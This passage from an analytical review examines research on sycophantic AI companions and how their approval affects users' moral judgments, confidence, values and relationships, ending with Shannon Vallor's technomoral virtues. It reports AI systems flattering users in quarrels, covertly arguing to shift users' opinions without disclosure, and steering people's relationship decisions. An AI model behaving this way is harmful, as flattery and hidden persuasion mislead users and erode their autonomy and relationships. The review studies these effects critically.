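Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the third experiment's transcripts. The approving AI mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the critical AI did. Fewer than 10% of its replies addressed how that person might see things, compared with a far larger share of the critical AI's replies.

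If a user cancels on a friend who is moving house and an AI replies, "A real friend would understand", the friend appears only as someone who should be more forgiving. The user already knows the friend had to move short-handed, but is not encouraged to think about it, as they would be if the AI asked, "How would you have felt?" If Haidt is right that people can change their minds by imagining themselves in another's place, a reply that leaves out what the friend went through makes such a change less likely.

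The evidence for this explanation is weak. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they had told the approving AI to take the view of someone who thought the user was right. That instruction alone might have kept the other person out of its replies. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect in users, in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with an approving AI made them no more likely to blame the other person than a conversation with a neutral AI, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. An approving AI may leave people as self-absorbed as they were. An experiment could test the explanation more directly by having an AI approve of the user while describing the other person's day in detail.

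### Why people trust replies that approve of them

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the experiments with friendly replies and live chats, they also trusted the approving AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

Participants rated the approving and disapproving AIs as equally objective. In written comments after the live chats, 7% of people who got approval and 8% of those who got disapproval said without being asked that the AI was fair or unbiased. Models often make approval sound like analysis. When someone asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In the experiment with human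 and AI labels, people who saw their adviser as more objective were also more affected by its approval.

This supports the claim that users mistake a companion's agreement for an independent opinion. But each participant used only one version of the AI and couldn't compare it with others. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try approving, neutral and challenging AIs in turn, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the approving one, typically because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so some people can apparently tell the difference when they see the alternatives.

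Warning people that an AI may validate them even when they are wrong seems to help only a little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an approving AI, and showed some of them a banner with this warning. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less and considered it slightly less objective, but felt no less understood. The warning didn't significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the range of plausible effects on how right people felt extended past the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. Everyone in the experiment talked to an approving AI, so it doesn't test whether the original finding replicates.

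An AI's agreement doesn't always win trust. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites studies in which the effect depended on the task and on how the AI expressed its agreement. Someone getting help with a technical problem has a practical reason to want to hear about mistakes. That reason may be less pressing for someone who has just been accused of letting a friend down.

### More confidence in the same decision

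An AI's approval can also strengthen a decision someone has already made. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people in South Korea to consider three dilemmas with no clearly correct answer. One was whether to tell a friend, just before the wedding, that the friend's fiancé had been unfaithful. Another was whether to support a sibling's failing business at the risk of losing a romantic partner. Participants chose an option, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o, and answered again.

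Each participant received a different style of reply for each of three dilemmas. When the AI praised their choice and disparaged the alternative, their confidence rose by 9.0 points on average. When it withheld judgment and stressed that the decision was theirs, confidence rose by 8.4 points. When it raised advantages and disadvantages of both options, confidence rose by 4.7 points.

People changed their choice in only three of 93 sessions (3.2%). In one style the AI endorsed whatever the person had chosen, and in another it avoided taking a position, so only the balanced replies gave people much reason to reconsider. The low rate therefore doesn't show that AI has little power over moral decisions. It is also consistent with the larger effects Cheng and colleagues found, because a person can become much less sure of an answer without giving it up.

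Participants also answered ten questions about how open-minded their thinking had been. They scored higher after balanced replies than after either of the other styles on all three parts of the questionnaire. On the part about dogmatism, where a higher score means less dogmatic thinking, they averaged 5.18 out of 7 after balanced replies, 4.29 after withheld judgment and 4.09 after active agreement. Ryu and colleagues asked these questions only after the conversations, so they couldn't measure any change. A conversation that presents both sides also gives people more to be open-minded about. The scores may therefore depend on the conversations as much as on the people, and they can't show whether anyone's capacity to reflect changed.

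The researchers describe their result as a trade-off between confidence and competence, but they didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. They also found no clear evidence that the style of reply affected how responsible people felt for their decisions. That result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051), and the study was too small to settle the question.

The interviews help explain why active agreement and withheld judgment had similar effects, despite being such different styles. One participant felt "there was no need to talk anymore" after active agreement. Most people found the withheld judgment insincere and lost interest in the conversation, while some took it as quiet approval. The example Ryu and colleagues give of this style tells people that "whatever you choose is valid", which isn't really neutral. A companion that said it was withholding judgment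 because it had heard only one side might have a different effect.

Agreement from an AI seems to affect political opinions in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control, and how certain they were of it, before the researchers assigned them to a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What research says about AI sycophancy*). Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them.

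Sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). This could matter in a quarrel, because someone who thinks they are kinder than most people may find it harder to believe that they have treated a friend badly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, however, people with an approving AI rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than people with a neutral one, although they leaned slightly towards rating themselves above people they knew.

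### Which people should AI be compared with?

The claim that AI approves more often than people do depends on which people researchers compare it with. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this objection in a July 2026 letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that approving replies had changed what participants intended to do, but questioned the use of popular online comments and expert advice as the human standard. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," the letter says (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

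In a response published under the same title, Cheng and colleagues argued that the right comparison depends on the AI's role. People use the same system as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, so no single group of humans is a perfect match. They had chosen people with no stake in the quarrel because users often expect AI to be neutral, and they got similar results when they used online crowdworkers instead of Reddit's verdicts. They agreed that close friends might respond differently, but said it was an open question whether this would widen or narrow the gap.

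Meng's objection is strongest for AI companions, which people treat more like friends than like strangers on a forum. If close friends approve 80% of the time, a companion that approves 87% of the time is not very unusual. But the objection doesn't affect the three experiments, because they compared one AI reply with another. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, approval had about the same effect under either label. Flattery from a friend might therefore do as much harm as flattery from a companion, so evidence that friends flatter each other would be a reason to worry about both.

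Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks disagreement between people is valuable. *In defense of social friction* (2026), her commentary on the study, appeared in the same issue of Science. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American. In her view, people learn how to behave partly from other people's honest reactions, so the more distorted feedback they get, the less they know about getting along with others.

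If Perry is right, the person who cancelled misses a chance to apologise and also loses practice at hearing a complaint, deciding how much of it is fair and answering it. But her prediction is about a capacity that develops over years, and Cheng and colleagues studied reactions to one conversation. Ryu and colleagues' interviews offer some support, since participants found the balanced AI's questions uncomfortable at first but later described their own positions as more "sophisticated" and "concrete". Kruger's finding that girls reasoned better after discussing dilemmas with a peer also offers some support. However, friction doesn't always teach people something. A friend's furious message may only make the person who cancelled more defensive, whereas an AI can object calmly.

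### From one conversation to an established companion

Most of these experiments lasted a single conversation. The main exception is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned 1,364 American adults to an approving, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. They asked those with an AI to have twelve conversations about situations in which approval might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

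Compared with the neutral AI, the approving one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the study's closest measure of willingness to change one's mind. People with the approving AI also spent no less time with others, but they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They had also become almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

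A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how an approving AI might weaken reflection without changing anyone's character. After one conversation with the approving AI, people were more likely to feel that they had discussed their problem enough than people who had talked to a neutral one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort. The person who cancelled might therefore keep the matter to themselves that evening and never hear an objection from somebody who knows both people involved.

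None of these researchers checked whether anyone apologised. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they should do about imaginary or past quarrels. After talking to a companion, a person who feels blameless may still apologise on seeing how tired their friend looks, or a person may never make the apology they intended. Small differences in intention could easily shrink, or occasionally grow, once the friend replies.

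Cheng, Ibrahim and Ryu's teams all ran their experiments with GPT-4o, which is an old model by late 2026. This is a bigger problem for estimates of how often AI approves than for estimates of how approval affects people, because people would probably react similarly to the same reassuring paragraph whichever model wrote it. Newer models might, though, choose more persuasive reasons or approve more selectively. The two follow-up studies led by Ibrahim also share authors with the original, so they aren't independent checks on it.

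The participants in these experiments also had no long-standing relationship with the AI they used. In the three-week trial, the AI kept no memory between conversations, whereas a companion may remember months of complaints about the same friend. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social effects at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, and described Cheng and colleagues' results as "a bit of a floor". It is plausible that companions approve more often, but harder to predict how much their approval would influence a long-term user. Someone who has confided in the same Replika for three years might trust its opinion far more than a new chatbot's, or might discount it, having noticed that it always takes their side.

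## Do companions change what their users value over time?

A companion might talk someone out of apologising for a broken promise without making them care less about promises in general. A change in that value would take months to show, and no experiment seems to have followed companion users long enough to measure one. Researchers have instead studied shorter-term changes in opinion, large collections of conversations, and users' accounts of themselves.

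Companions could affect values in four ways. They could entrench a value the user already has, such as putting their own rest before other people's plans, by agreeing with it until the user stops questioning it. They could steer the user towards a new value. They could change the user's self-image, perhaps by convincing them that they are generous and that others exploit them. And they could change the user's habits with other people, so that the user confides in friends less often or expects more of them.

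One companion could do all of these at once, but the evidence for each would look different. Steering should change a person's answers on a questionnaire, but entrenchment might not, because someone who gives the same answer before and after six months with a companion may have become much harder to persuade.

### Five minutes of moral persuasion

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about chatbots steering users' values. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and showed each one eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. Participants rated each case from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral),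 talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the case again.

In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating without revealing that it was doing so. In the four control rounds, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

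If a participant's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by asking about the pressures on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, for example by asking about foreseeable harm. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose between the two at random.

| Cases | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
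| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row covers fewer people because the other 21 had rated all four discussed cases 5 or higher. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly, in either direction, from those given right after the chat.

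### Would the ratings have changed anyway?

Some of this change may be regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled opinion plus chance factors, such as their mood or a hasty reading of the case. An unusually high rating is more likely than most to have been raised by chance, so the same person will tend to give a lower one next time. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot always argued in the direction ratings would tend to drift without it. The control average could hide this drift because it combined high ratings that would tend to fall with low ones that would tend to rise.

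Regression to the mean could have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the average rating is 6 and that ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.7. Without any chatbot, cases that started at 7.48 would fall on average to 6 + 0.7 × 1.48 ≈ 7.04, and cases that started at 3.19 would rise to 6 − 0.7 × 2.81 ≈ 4.03. Regression would account for about two thirds of the two-week change towards leniency and more than half of the change towards strictness.

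Teng and colleagues reply to this objection in their supplementary material. They split the control cases by whether the initial rating was above or below 5, and compared each group with the cases on which the chatbot had pushed in the matching direction. Straight after the chats, the targeted ratings had changed significantly, but the control ratings had not changed significantly in either group. This is good evidence that the conversations caused the immediate change, since chance drift would have affected the control ratings too.

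The reply works less well for the two weeks that followed. Control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly during that time, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But the control ratings may have ended up falling by the same total amount, in which case the chatbot only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. Teng and colleagues could check this by comparing the total change from the first rating to the last in the matched sets, but they don't report that comparison.

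The control conversations also don't show what caused the immediate change. Talking about any case for five minutes might moderate people's opinions of it, whichever side the chatbot took. Choosing the chatbot's side at random would solve both problems, because some people who already condemned the manager would then hear reasons to condemn him more.

Changing how people rate four cases is also not the same as changing their values. Participants rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those ratings had disappeared two weeks later. Someone who had come to care less about favouritism would presumably want less punishment for it. Teng and colleagues answer that punishment is a separate kind of judgment and that they hadn't told the chatbot to target it. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the term "moral values" overstates what changed.

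### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested steering over a longer period and in more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot service, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

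The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also estimated how much each would have shifted a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The covert argument would have shifted it by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation by 21 points.

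Covert argument had so little effect partly because many participants never encountered it. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics five weeks into the study to encourage suitable conversations.

Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people who did encounter it by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the open conversation. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income when it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, whereas people in the covert group might have last heard about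 basic income weeks earlier.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Studies by Teng and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues both found that a concentrated discussion can shift an opinion. Teng and colleagues report lasting changes after five-minute conversations, which most resemble Velez and colleagues' single open conversation about basic income. In both cases, the chatbot spent the whole time on one question and people gave their opinion straight afterwards. Velez and colleagues found almost no lasting change after eight weeks of scattered remarks.

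Both teams also chose topics on which opinions should be easy to change. Teng and colleagues picked cases that people in a pilot study had considered moderately immoral, and Velez and colleagues picked a policy that most Americans have thought about little. A person's loyalty to a close friend is probably harder to change than their opinion on these topics.

A smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their main one provides better evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable chatbot improved opinions of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later among some 2,500 people. Random assignment rules out regression to the mean as an explanation, but the effect was on opinions of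 social media rather than on moral values.

The covert chatbot had little effect because it had to wait for a chance to bring up basic income, whereas companion users often bring up relevant subjects themselves. Someone who talks every evening about people who have let them down brings up loyalty far more often than the voters brought up basic income, and may spend an hour on it. A companion could therefore influence values about relationships more than the 1-point result suggests.

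On the other hand, even users of the restrained covert chatbot were somewhat more likely than users of the ordinary version to think their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less inclined to keep using it. A companion that kept arguing against its user's values might soon lose the user, while one that agreed with them would not have this problem. Companies that want to keep their customers therefore have more reason to build companions that entrench values than companions that replace them.

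### Entrenching what users already value

A companion can entrench a value only if it keeps supporting that value, and current systems seem prone to do so. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research with Penn State University on models that remember past conversations or store a profile of the user. Over long conversations, these features often made the models more likely to agree too readily or to mirror the user's point of view. Shomik Jain, one of the researchers, warned that "you may find yourself in an echo chamber that you can't escape."

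Users may also reveal more to a companion that remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice every day for five days. For some, the AI remembered earlier sessions; for others, it had a profile drawn from a questionnaire; and for the rest, it had no personal information. People revealed more about themselves as the days went by, and the number of disclosures rose fastest in the group whose AI remembered earlier sessions. People in that group didn't seem to notice, since they described their conversations as no more intimate than the other groups did.

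It is much less clear whether any of this entrenches people's values. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an approving AI with a neutral one and found no such effect on certainty. But the AI had no memory, and three weeks may be too short for one to appear.

A better test would measure resistance to persuasion. Researchers could give people an agreeable or a neutral companion for several months, then have a person give them a strong argument against something they value. If the agreeable companion had entrenched that value, its users would change their views less than the neutral companion's users, even if both groups had answered every earlier questionnaire the same way.

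### People who hand their moral judgments to an AI

Experiments can't show how often people let an AI make moral judgments for them in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people doing this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team used Claude models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of them, so that nobody read an individual user's messages.

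Sharma and colleagues consider a value judgment distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning that it doesn't reflect the person's own values. In their hypothetical example, someone believes that a local forest is ecologically important, but an AI pressures them, without their realizing it, into thinking that economic needs should come first. The person is still right about the facts but has lost touch with what matters to them.

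A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers counted something easier to see. They looked for conversations with the potential for distortion, in which users handed moral judgments to Claude. They graded each one by how far the user did so. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research:

| Level | What the user does | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
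| Moderate | Regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, the three levels make up about 2% of all conversations. Severe cases are rare, but if people had 100 million conversations a day with an AI that behaved the same way, about 48,000 would be severe. Many of the conversations counted were about computer programming and other work in which moral questions hardly arise. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

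The severe cases often resembled the quarrels that people take to companions. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly", sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do. Users seldom disagreed, and some appeared to end relationships because of Claude's judgments. They had usually asked for those judgments, so Claude was not imposing them.

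Sharma and colleagues found no case in that week in which Claude had demonstrably distorted a user's values. They could have detected one only if the user had recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. People who regret a decision months later seldom return to the old chat to say so, and people whose values have gradually changed may never notice. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such distortion happens.

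The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, being off by one level can mean confusing moderate cases with severe ones. Claude's users may also differ from users of Replika or Character.AI, who are more likely to want a relationship with the AI.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. Approval fell below average when a conversation contained signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgments or actions, though this is partly true by definition because such signs often include regret. Still, the ratings suggest that a developer who relied on immediate approval would learn about the pleasant part of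 the experience and miss much of what came later.

Conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have become more willing to ask for personal advice, or the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed.

The definition is open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering its user, even with good intentions. If someone who often cancels on friends adopted a stricter view of promises simply because Claude told them to, this would count as a risk to their values even if it made them a better friend. If Claude instead encouraged selfishness that was authentically theirs, that would not count as a distortion. The measure is therefore useful for finding people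 who have stopped judging for themselves, but it could easily miss a companion that entrenches a bad value.

### How companions affect self-image

People's values are tied to the kind of person they believe they are. Someone who thinks of themselves as a reliable friend will probably be troubled by cancelling on a friend. If they came to see themselves as someone who gives too much, the same cancellation might look like progress.

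The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger argues in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that companions can influence how users see themselves, much as people do. Someone whose friends laugh at their jokes may conclude that they are funny, and someone whom others call stubborn may come to believe it. A companion also reacts to its user and describes them, but it has much less information than people do, because it relies on what the user tells it and can't watch how the user treats others or hear what their friends think.

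Leuenberger sees benefits in conversations with a companion. They revolve around the user, so they can prompt reflection as a diary does, and people may find it easier to tell a companion something embarrassing or to repeat a worry that would tire a friend. Talking through such things could reveal an inconsistency or self-deception. Companions also let people explore their identity by trying out a side of themselves, or a completely different character, without anyone judging them. Someone whose family has always dismissed their ambitions might discover this way that they want a different life.

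The same agreeableness carries risks. Leuenberger points out that companions tend not to respond to cruelty with the anger or rejection a person would show. A user who insults a companion and gets a patient reply may conclude that the insult was harmless. They may then bring a false view of themselves to relationships with people who can be hurt. Leuenberger also worries that users who grow accustomed to a relationship that requires no empathy may show less of it in their friendships.

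In the academic version of the argument, *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), Leuenberger adds that a user's beliefs may not fit their experience. Someone might believe that the companion feels nothing and still feel loved, and may then find it hard to say whether being loved is part of who they are. Stigma can make this worse, because other people may ridicule a relationship that has become important to the user's identity.

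Whether affirmation helps depends on whether the user's self-image is accurate. Suppose two people tell a companion they are selfish. One has spent years looking after a demanding parent and feels guilty about taking a weekend off. The other regularly lets friends down. Reassurance could correct the carer's self-image and make the other person's less accurate, but a companion that is told only "I'm so selfish" cannot tell them apart. It would have to ask what they had done and rely on an honest answer.

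Leuenberger uses philosophical argument to identify ways a companion could change someone's self-image, but doesn't show how often that happens. The experimental evidence that sycophantic chatbots inflate people's opinions of themselves is slight and mixed.

### Changes in habits with other people

Some users of AI companions say the relationship has changed what they want from people. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Most of them also shared key moments from their conversations. Several said the relationship had improved their communication skills, clarified what they wanted in a partner, and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. But participants also described it as a drug they couldn't give up, and said it had left them less interested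 in human romance.

Higher expectations could be an improvement or a loss. A person who used to put up with contempt may learn to value respect. Another may come to expect a partner never to be tired or need comforting, which no human can manage. Chen and Hiniker found both reasonable and unrealistic expectations.

Some long-term Replika users say their friends now seem less empathetic, or that people in general seem more boring. One speculative explanation is that constant sympathy makes people less sensitive to ordinary kindness. It is just as possible that Replika appealed most to people who already found their friends cold.

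These self-reports are valuable because only users can describe what the relationship means to them, but the reports can't establish that the companion caused the change. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and direct messages, so they may have reached those with the strongest feelings about AI romance. Only four of the 16 relationships had lasted more than a year. People in their early twenties also change what they want from a partner for many other reasons.

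Larger surveys can show whether companion use is associated with other problems. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour, studied people who used Character.AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), those who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being.

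The researchers studied people's everyday use and did not assign anyone to confide in a companion, so confiding may have made people lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to confide. A third factor, such as a bereavement, could have caused both. The study also measured well-being rather than values, and someone can become unhappier without valuing their friends any less.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, talk to a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, while the AI did no better than the journal. This is causal evidence that the companion was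 a poor substitute for human contact, but it doesn't show that the companion did harm, and the study didn't measure the students' values.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in habits. After five days of relationship advice from an AI, people were more accepting of others seeking advice, care or friendship from chatbots. Those whose AI remembered them, or had no personal information about them, also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose AI had a questionnaire profile of them did not.

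Everyone in that experiment used an AI, so it can't show that AI advice made people less comfortable with human advice. Being asked the same questions twice, or thinking about relationship problems for a week, might have had that effect. The random assignment does support the narrower conclusion that the kind of personalisation made a difference. At the end, people with the questionnaire version were significantly more comfortable asking experts than those with the impersonal version. They were also more comfortable asking friends, though that difference was less certain. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI which recites a stored profile seems more like a machine, so people may be less inclined to treat it as a replacement for a person.

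If people do start to avoid asking friends for advice, the effect on their values might be indirect. The person who cancelled could still sincerely believe in friendship while practising it less. Philosophers call one possible result moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. None of these studies lasted long enough to detect it.

### What is known about adolescents

Much of the concern about companions focuses on teenagers, whose values are still forming, but the main experiments provide little evidence about them. Teng and colleagues' participants were mostly in their early twenties, Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters, and the British Columbia study used university students. Chen and Hiniker deliberately studied people who had begun AI relationships as young adults.

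Surveys show that many adolescents use AI for company or personal advice. Chen and Hiniker also cite a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which about one in five American high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had been in such a relationship themselves could be lower, since a whole class could answer yes because of one well-known case.

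Companions may influence adolescents more than adults. A 14-year-old has had fewer friendships to compare a companion with, and may be relying on early relationships to learn what people owe each other. Kruger found that girls reasoned better after discussing dilemmas with a peer than with their mothers, which suggests that children gain something from arguing with equals. A companion that replaced many of those arguments might therefore do more damage at 9 or 14 than at 40. But Kruger didn't study AI, and a companion that challenged a child's reasoning might have some of the same benefits.

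There are also reasons to be less worried about teenagers. Most spend their days among classmates, parents and teachers who readily contradict them, and the large majority of children in the Common Sense census said they would take a personal problem to a person first. Adolescents' values also change a good deal without AI, so an effect that seemed important at 14 might be gone by 18. The freedom Leuenberger describes to explore an identity may be especially useful at this age. For example, a teenager who has begun to doubt the family's religion might want to think aloud before telling anyone who would be upset.

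To learn which of these effects matters most, researchers would have to follow adolescents for years and measure how they treat people as well as what they say they value. Comparing teenagers who use companions with those who don't would have the same problem as the survey of Character.AI users, since lonely or unhappy teenagers may be more likely to start using companions. Few ethics committees would approve an experiment that gave children a flattering companion for several years.

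Changes in company policy might help researchers test whether companions change what their users value. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, 17-year-olds lost access to it while otherwise similar 18-year-olds kept it. Researchers could compare users just below the age limit with those just above it, although some teenagers will have lied about their age and others will have moved to a different app.

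## What are technomoral virtues, and would they protect moral reflection?

People who worry about agreeable companions can try to change the companions or prepare their users. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has made the best-known case for preparing users. She argues that people need technomoral virtues, character traits that help them live well with new technologies. Her book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) came out a year before Replika and deals with social media, surveillance, robots and human enhancement, so applying her argument to AI companions means extending it.

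### Why Vallor starts with character

Virtue ethics starts from the question of what kind of person to be, while its main rivals start from which rules to follow or which action would have the best consequences. A virtue is a trait, such as honesty or courage, that reliably leads a person to act well, and it takes judgment as well as good intentions. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, explains that honest people have learned how much of the truth to tell, to whom, when and in what way. An honest manager would tell a bereaved colleague about a serious mistake in their work, but would probably wait until after the funeral.

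Vallor thinks such judgment matters more when technology is changing quickly. A review of *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces her argument to what she calls "acute technosocial opacity", the difficulty of foreseeing what new technologies will do, especially in combination. People can't choose well by adding up consequences they can't foresee. Fixed rules also fail, because their writers had older technology in mind. A parent in 2017 might have told a teenager never to confide in strangers online. That rule doesn't cover a homework assistant that remembers the teenager's argument with a friend last week and asks how it turned out.

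The same opacity could be a problem for virtue ethics, though. If we can't foresee how companions will affect people, we may not know which traits will help. Vallor partly accepts this. According to *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"*, a summary of her book, she offers her list of virtues as a starting point and expects people to revise it. The reviewer agrees that the pace of change is now unusual, but thinks she sometimes exaggerates how new the situation is, since the move from farms to factories transformed families and communities long before computers did.

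### What she takes from Aristotle, Confucian ethics and Buddhism

Vallor wants an ethic that people around the world could share, so she looks for common ground among three ancient traditions. Aristotle held that people acquire virtues through practice and need practical wisdom to apply them. Confucian ethics emphasizes relationships and roles, such as being someone's parent or friend. Buddhist ethics offers ways of training attention and compassion, including a Mahayana meditation in which people imagine exchanging themselves with others.

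These traditions disagree about what a good life is, and the reviewer notes that their moral heroes would find much to criticise in one another. Vallor therefore borrows mainly their ideas about how people become good. She finds seven elements of moral self-cultivation in all three:

| Element | What it involves | After a broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Moral habituation | Repeating good actions, often by following a role model, until they become easier and even enjoyable | Keeping small promises when tired |
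| Relational understanding | Seeing what particular relationships and roles call for | Asking what this friend was counting on |
| Reflective self-examination | Comparing one's daily conduct with one's ideals and learning one's own weaknesses | Noticing a habit of cancelling |
| Intentional self-direction | Taking responsibility for one's character and wanting to improve it | Deciding to become more reliable |
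| Moral attention | Noticing the facts that matter morally | Realising that the friend had no time to find other help |
| Prudential judgment | Choosing good means to a good end | Deciding whether to ring or visit |
| Appropriate extension of moral concern | Caring about the right beings, at the right time and to the right degree | Thinking about the friend's day as well as one's own |

Vallor considers the last of these the hardest to cultivate. Taking charge of one's own character is also harder for people whose basic needs aren't met, so someone who turns to an AI companion because they are exhausted and have nobody else to talk to may find it especially difficult.

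### The twelve technomoral virtues

Vallor's twelve virtues mostly have familiar names, but she defines them with technology in mind:

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Respecting the truth and knowing how to express it well |
| Self-control | Choosing, and ideally wanting, the things that most help people flourish |
| Humility | Recognising the limits of our technological knowledge and control |
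| Justice | Seeking a fair distribution of technology's benefits and risks, and caring how it affects people's rights and welfare |
| Courage | Fearing and hoping intelligently about what technology may bring |
| Empathy | Being open to other people's emotions in a way that leads to caring action |
| Care | Meeting other people's needs personally, skilfully and with feeling |
| Civility | Deliberating and working with fellow citizens towards shared goods |
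| Flexibility | Adapting actions, beliefs and feelings to new or frustrating conditions |
| Perspective | Understanding moral events as parts of a larger whole |
| Magnanimity | Rising above petty quarrels and showing moral ambition |
| Technomoral wisdom | Bringing the other virtues and the seven elements together in a well-lived life |

The reviewer finds the list rather loose. An Aristotelian might say that flexibility and perspective belong to every virtue and aren't separate virtues. The reviewer would also add discretion, the disposition to share information and feelings only where it is appropriate. This seems useful for companion users, because a person who describes a quarrel to a companion may be passing a friend's private messages and troubles to a company without the friend's consent.

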